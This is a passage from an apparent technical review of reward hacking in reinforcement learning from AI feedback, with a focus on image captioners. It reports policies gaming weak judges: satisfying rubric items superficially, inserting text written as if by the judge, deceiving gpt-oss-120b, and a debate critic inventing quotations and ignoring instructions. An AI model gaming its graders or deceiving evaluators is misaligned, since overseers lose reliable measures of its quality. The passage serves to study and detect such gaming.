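Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weaker judge was false. The judge typically gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or touched on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

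On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. On medical questions, the three models that compared responses preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

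| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that ruled something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses also became longer and contained more false claims.

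The stronger judge reduced the damage. In a comparison of all four training runs, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the rubrics is correlational, that they trained only one policy per setting, and that their final evaluation still relies on language models. Given the findings of Liu and colleagues, favorable judgments from those models would be weak evidence. Their unfavorable judgments are more informative because they show that the policy had not learned to fool the models when they judged without the rubrics.

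If a caption rubric mainly listed things to mention, it would leave the same gap as CapRL's questions, although the judge that supplies the reward here could in principle check the whole caption.

The policy's probabilities may help developers decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, this probability approaches the probability with the rubric in view. The gap between the two closely followed the scores from the three models, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. But the gap only shows when the policy stops learning to meet the rubric, not what the rubric leaves out.

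### Debate training

Another approach is to have a second model look for errors before the judge rules. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style math problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on another model's verdicts.) One policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned two roles:

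1. As the generator, the policy writes a solution.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution and writes a short argument that the solution is wrong.
3. A weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

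A misleading solution now earns less if the critic can expose the error. The generator and critic share weights, so they also improve together. The critic is needed only in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the deployed model gives only the generator's first response.

Without a critic, the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the 4.7-point difference between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

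The higher peak is a modest gain. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was easier to mislead, but letting the generator reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Letting the generator reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

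The critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment, and penalised longer ones. They think training with debate would usually lead to hacking without a restriction like this. But a short critique may not be able to explain a subtle error.

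Even with the limit, the critic raised trivial objections and used bold and capital letters for emphasis. With a weakened judge, the critic also invented quotations and errors. It ignored instructions to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. The generator still improved, which suggests that the critic found enough real errors to make honest solutions the better strategy.

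Whether debate helps also depends on how the critic compares with the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems without training them. Debate made the judge more accurate in three pairs, mostly because the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairs, neither condition held and debate made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

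For VLMs, this means a critic must find something in the image that the judge missed, and the judge must then look for it. In the museum example, a critic could object that the bar for 2023 shows 9,000 visitors. This helps if the judge checks the chart again, but a judge that accepts the critic's claims without checking would also accept a false objection to a correct answer.

Kenton and colleagues tested only math, where answers are clearly right or wrong. They warn that sound arguments may be harder to tell from merely persuasive ones in subjective tasks. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator.

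### Letting a critic choose what to check

In debate, the judge has to decide whether to believe the critic. Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC) avoids this by sending the critic's objection to an external validator, which checks it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed RLAC for long outputs that can fail in many ways.

Suppose an output a for a prompt s must satisfy every criterion c in a long list, and R(s, a, c) is 1 if it satisfies c and 0 if it doesn't. The output is fully correct only if the product of all these values is 1. Since each value is either 0 or 1,

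$$\prod_{c} R(s, a, c) = \min_{c} R(s, a, c)$$

One failed criterion is enough to reject a response, so once a critic finds one, the others don't need checking. Checking a claim at random would usually miss the few false ones in a long caption, but a critic that recognises the most doubtful claim could find an error much more often.

When Wu and colleagues trained text-only models to write short biographies, each round worked as follows:

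1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and proposes a fact that is likely to be wrong.
3. The validator, an automatic fact-checker called FactScore, checks that fact against Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic's choice counts as a success and the biography as a failure. If the fact is right, the results are reversed.
5. DPO trains the generator to prefer the successful biographies. It trains the critic in the same way, using four proposals for each biography.

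The next table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS checks every fact, while ArmoRM, a reward model, gives the whole biography a single score.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
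| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC achieved slightly higher precision than FactTune-FS with less than a fifth of the checks, though its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. FactScore supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so these results don't show whether RLAC also exploited FactScore's mistakes.

On programming problems, the critic proposed test cases that the generated program was likely to fail. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran a fixed set of tests reached 55.9, even though it used about ten times as many training problems.

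The critic has to keep learning along with the generator. In the programming experiments, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator learned to get past them. In the biography experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B, training with a frozen critic gave slightly higher precision than training with one that kept learning (0.825 compared with 0.817). But the generator trained with the frozen critic learned to say less, and produced 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the learning critic.

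RLAC also depends on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision fell slightly below the untrained model's. Their main experiments covered biographies and programs, for which Wikipedia and software tests provide fairly reliable checks. They also report that the method generalises to a set of medical questions, and they expect it to work for other open-ended tasks.

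An image offers no equally simple source of facts. If RLAC trained a captioner, the critic could pick out the claim that a boy at the market stall is holding a balloon, but something would still have to check whether the boy is there. Human labels could settle this for objects already marked in the image. For other claims, the validator would probably be another VLM, which would check only one claim instead of a whole caption but would still have no reference answer.

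## Testing whether a higher reward means a better model

The average reward usually rises during training, whichever grader supplies it. The captions may have improved, or the policy may have learned to exploit what the grader overlooks, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases. Developers therefore need other measurements, which can reveal more kinds of failure if they have less in common with the reward.

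| Test | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same grader on new data | Memorised training examples | Every weakness of the grader |
| A different grader | Habits that suit only the training grader | Weaknesses that both graders share |
| A different task | Outputs that are useful only for earning the reward | Errors that don't affect the new task |
| Human raters | Errors and mannerisms that models accept | Errors that people overlook or never see |
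| A control run with an uninformative reward | Gains that don't depend on what the reward measures | Flaws in the benchmark that measures the gain |

### The same grader on new data

If the grader is reliable, new data can be a demanding test of whether the model has improved. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about plots with 8 or 12 labelled points, such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. A program checked the answers. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, which memorising the training plots could not explain.

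The training reward was a poor guide to this progress. It exceeded 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but accuracy on new plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75. Developers who stopped training when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the improvement.

Testing on new data is much less informative when the model can exploit the grader. The model that Zhou trained on its own verdicts received far more approval on test problems too, but its accuracy on them had not improved.

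### A different grader

A captioner might learn phrasing that helps only the executor it trained with. To test this, Gou and colleagues trained RAPID's captioner with R1-Distilled-7B as the executor, then used Qwen3-8B to answer the benchmark questions and averaged the results over seven benchmarks.

| Policy | Before caption training | After caption training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.1 | 47.9 |
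| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 | 51.9 |

The two larger policies improved on all seven benchmarks and the smallest on five. Gou and colleagues also tried other readers and report that the gain stayed the same or grew with stronger ones. With the trained 7B captioner, the average was 51.0 for Qwen3-4B, 53.2 for Qwen3-8B and 53.6 for Qwen3-14B. The captions are therefore useful to more than one reader, but the readers are related because R1-Distilled-7B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further.

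Changing the executor would not expose leaked answers, because any competent executor can copy "2023 had the fewest visitors". It would also not expose invented objects unless the new questions involved them. Changing the judge can fail in a similar way. Policies trained on small judges' grades also received undeservedly high grades from gpt-oss-120b.

### A different task

Xing and colleagues tested CapRL's captions as training data for new VLMs. They built each VLM by joining an existing language model to an existing vision encoder, the part that processes the image. They then trained it in three stages, using a standard set of captions to connect the two parts, then detailed captions, then examples of instructions and answers. They changed only the captions in the second stage, or skipped that stage.

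The finished VLMs answered questions directly from images, whereas the Prism evaluation used a text-only model that read captions. The table gives averages over 12 benchmarks. ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion are older public sets of detailed captions.

| Captions in the second stage | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| ShareGPT4V, 1 million | 56.7 | 59.0 | 56.4 |
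| DenseFusion, 1 million | 57.1 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| CapRL, 1 million | 59.7 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| CapRL, 5 million | 62.0 | 63.8 | 62.2 |

The last column is the most informative because InternLM2.5-7B is from a different model family than CapRL's executor. CapRL led DenseFusion by 2.2 points with InternLM2.5-7B, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 points with the two Qwen models. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on a Qwen model learning from the captions.

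The caption sets cover different images, so Xing and colleagues also had CapRL-3B write new captions for the older sets' images. With Qwen2.5-3B, the new captions raised the average score by 2.0 points on ShareGPT4V's images and 2.8 on DenseFusion's. With DenseFusion's images, the score rose by 9.7 points on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended answers, and by 5.6 on InfoVQA, but fell by 0.2 on GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes.

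These results show that CapRL's captions are good training data, but they don't show how much of that quality came from the reward. The main comparisons don't include captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning. That model is newer than both of the other caption sets, and its captions might have beaten them without the extra training. CapRL's captions may also help partly because they are longer and provide more text to learn from.

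Occasional false details in the captions, such as an invented bicycle, also have little effect on the test result, because the new VLM learns from a million captions. Such an error matters much more to someone who relies on the caption that contains it.

Lu and colleagues tested whether training on video captions improved the starting model's answers to questions about videos. After two rounds of VCap training, its score rose from 60.8 to 63.1 on MMVU, from 57.0 to 60.4 on VideoMMMU and from 45.6 to 46.4 on LVBench, but fell from 74.2 to 73.9 on MLVU. The average of these four scores rose from 59.4 to 61.0. (The paper gives averages of 60.99 and 63.82, which don't match its individual scores.) The gain is modest, but VCap's reward never involved answering questions.

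After RAPID's caption training, the 7B policy's average fell from 45.9 to 44.7 when it answered from the image without a separate reader. Another 100 steps of training on answers brought it back to 46.0. The caption reward had improved the descriptions that the policy wrote for other models but slightly weakened its own problem-solving.

### Human raters

Gou and colleagues had four people compare captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without caption training, for 100 questions from the MathVista benchmark. The raters preferred the trained model's caption for 62% of the questions and the other caption for 6%, and called 32% ties. Because both captions came from versions of the same model, this is good evidence that the training helped.

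GPT-4o also preferred the trained model's captions overall, in comparisons of 1,000 samples from each benchmark. It agreed with the human raters 87% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (85%). However, its instructions were to ignore any solution in a caption, so its verdicts don't show whether the captions leaked answers.

Lu and colleagues checked the reward against human judgment. They collected captions from VCap and four larger models for the same 500 images, then ranked each image's five captions by VCap's reward and by human judgment. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two rankings agreed on which caption was better. Agreement averaged 61.1% over the ten pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, and exceeded 50% for nine of them. It was highest, at 71.7%, for the pair VCap and GPT-5.4.

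This agreement is weak, and part of it may arise because Lu and colleagues count ties as agreement, which raises the rate expected by chance. If the reward tied on 22% of comparisons and its preferences were random on the rest, agreement would be 61%. They don't report the number of ties.

A preference for length could also explain much of the agreement. In the table, a rank of 1 is best.

| Captioner | Average words | Average rank by reward | Average rank by people |
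|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 1,511 | 1.46 | 2.27 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 2.19 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 3.42 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 3.71 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 4.21 | 3.47 |

The reward ranked the five models in order of caption length. Choosing the longer caption matched people's preferences 59% of the time on *CapArena*, though that benchmark used different captions. People also ranked VCap first, but the reward put it much further ahead of Gemini than they did. The annotation rules asked for rankings by accuracy, completeness and granularity (fineness of detail), none of which penalises a caption for being too long.

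The raters also depended on a model to find possible errors. Qwen3-VL-235B compared the captions and listed omissions and false claims, an automatic filter removed obvious mistakes from the list, and people checked the rest. Of the 7,099 false claims it reported, only 3,101 (44%) passed both checks. The checks could remove mistaken reports but could not add errors that the model had missed. VCap started from a smaller Qwen3-VL model, so the two may overlook some of the same errors.

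This comparison supports the claim that VCap's captions compete with those of much larger models. It doesn't measure how much the reward improved VCap's captions, because it doesn't include VCap's starting model.

### Rewards that carry no information

A control run tests whether the score would have risen without the original reward. In the simplest version, developers repeat the training with random rewards. If the score rises almost as much as before, the original reward contributed little to the gain.

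In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct rewards, so only 7.7 points of the improvement required correct feedback.

Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping can make training with random rewards favour whatever the model already tends to write, even though such rewards can't favour correct answers. Suppose clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one batch. A token with probability 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it, because it can rise by only 11% before its probability is 1. Clipping therefore restrains decreases for both tokens but increases only for the rare one. Over many random updates, this can make the tokens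 the model already favours more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning by writing computer code without running it. Training with random or other uninformative rewards raised the share of its answers that did this from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the rewards that improved Qwen.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the gains mainly to test problems in Qwen's earlier training data. As Gupta and Joshi recount, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, which Qwen could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

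Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable under random rewards, but find that this alone does not improve its answers. They also argue that random rewards can help even when the test data is not contaminated. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

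A weak baseline can also exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, changing only the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

The prompt also affects training with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model on sequences of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether a math instruction accompanied the tokens, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction can elicit behaviour that training then reinforces, even when neither the question nor the reward contains useful information.

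### What this means for gains on Qwen models

Most captioners in this field, including CapRL, VCap and CCCaption, started as Qwen models. RAPID's result with InternVL3-8B adds less variety than it seems to, because that model's language component is Qwen2.5-7B. A gain shown only on Qwen could come from behaviors that almost any reward would strengthen. To test for this, researchers could repeat the experiment on unrelated models and train the same model with random rewards.

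Some existing runs partly serve this purpose. Xing and colleagues trained the same Qwen policy on grades from each of two judges. Its Prism average changed by −1.5 points with one judge and +2.6 with the other, compared with +8.4 with CapRL's reward. So reinforcement learning on a Qwen model doesn't automatically produce CapRL's full gain.

RAPID's results are less reassuring. When the executor could copy the policy's tentative solution instead of relying on the caption, the 7B policy got worse, but the 3B policy still gained 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 under the normal reward. Much of the 3B policy's improvement may not have depended much on how well the reward measured caption quality.

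A better control would keep the form of the reward and remove only its meaning. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a control for a reward based on which part of an image the policy attends to. It replaces the relevant region with a random region of the same area, fixed across all outputs about that image. For CapRL, the equivalent would be to grade each caption on questions about a different image. Any remaining gain would have to come from general writing habits or the training procedure.

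### Training without the images

A control experiment on a VLM can also remove the image instead of making the reward uninformative. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, using correct rewards in every run but varying what accompanied each question. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of the test problems correctly. The table shows each run's gain over that score in percentage points.

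| What accompanied each question in training | Gain when tested with images | Gain when tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| A blank grey image | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training on blank images produced about half of the gain from normal training, and 78% of it for the 7B model. The trained models still needed the images at test time, so the usual test of whether a model relies on images would not have revealed that much of the gain came from training without them. Training on blank images still produced 51% of the gain on questions for which the starting model already gave a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain the result.

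Models can answer many training questions without seeing the images. Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on free-form questions from ViRL39K, which RAPID trains on, when the images were removed.

To remove the shortcut, Ye and colleagues wrote plot questions that never name the point to look for and whose answers differ from plot to plot. By step 30, training with the plots had raised a model's accuracy on new 20-point plots from 42.5% to 74.0%, while training with blank images had produced almost none of this gain. Adding a caption that answered the training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the plots and rewards stayed the same.

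They also measured perception by asking the same question about two images that differ in one detail, which changes the answer. The model earns credit only if it answers correctly for both images. For example, two copies of the museum chart could show 9,000 and 11,000 visitors in 2023. A model that ignores the chart will give the same answer twice and get no credit.

### How far to optimise a proxy

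A reward that improves the policy at first can harm it later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using text-only models. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judgment and labelled the data used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

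For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The gold score peaks at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 4.5, about 1.8 above its starting value, and the whole improvement is gone by d ≈ 12.2. If β is 0.3, the peak moves out to d ≈ 10.3 and the improvement rises to about 3.1. A policy can therefore be optimised further against a better proxy before its gold score starts to fall. A KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance.

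Later experiments found the same rise and fall with language-model judges. However, the curve is misleading if the policy learns to deceive the gold judge, as happened with gpt-oss-120b.

VLMs can also lose skills that neither the reward nor the main benchmark measures. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 400 steps, with real images and correct answers. In two runs, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy at finding a named point and reading its coordinate, tested on pairs of plots, rose slightly from 45.5% by step 100 but ended at 40.7% and 41.3%. The model could get the training problems right without this skill, so the decline could happen even if the grader made no mistakes.

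Developers of a captioning model could miss a similar loss if they tracked only the average score. Testing each important skill separately and repeatedly throughout training would reveal the loss earlier.

### Evaluator stress tests

Developers can also look for signs that a score depends on the wrong things. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) make controlled changes to an output and measure the effect on its score. Some changes affect only features that a policy could exploit, such as formatting, and a separate check confirms that these changes preserve the meaning.

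Suppose a judge gives a caption of the market stall 6 out of 10. Putting the same facts under headings raises the grade to 8, while correcting the price from £3 to £2 raises it only to 6.5. This judge is more sensitive to layout than to accuracy. If headings also become more common during training, part of the rising reward probably comes from layout. *When the Judge Gets Played* used the same idea in an experiment where reformatting alone made GPT-4o accept more answers.

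Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 human-labelled outputs from text tasks, covering two training methods and two judges. Precision was 74.2%, so about a quarter of the outputs it flagged did not exploit the evaluator. Recall was 78.6%, so it missed about a fifth of the outputs that did. On 2,156 episodes from traditional reinforcement-learning environments, where exploits included using bugs in simulated physics, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7%.

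Precision would be lower when exploitation is rare, as it often is early in training. If half of the labelled text outputs were exploits of the evaluator, the reported figures would imply that the test also flags about 27% of outputs that aren't exploits. With the same error rates, if only 5% of outputs were exploits, just 13% of the flagged outputs would be exploits.

The share of flagged outputs may be more useful than any single flag. Under the same assumptions, the share would be 27% with no exploitation, 30% if 5% of outputs were exploits and 53% if half were. A steady rise would justify inspecting the outputs, although a small increase would be easy to miss. Akter and colleagues report that warning signs appeared before quality declined, and that acting on them added 8.3 points to the rate at which people preferred the model's outputs.

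They also tracked how closely the proxy score followed a measure of true quality. The same tracking method worked in both text tasks and traditional environments, but each domain needed its own set of controlled changes. For a captioner, the changes might include paraphrasing a true sentence, adding praise for the caption, or inserting an object that isn't in the image. The first two should not raise the score, and the third should lower it. Such tests can reveal only the weaknesses their designers think to probe, and someone may still have to look at the image to check that a change to a caption is harmless.
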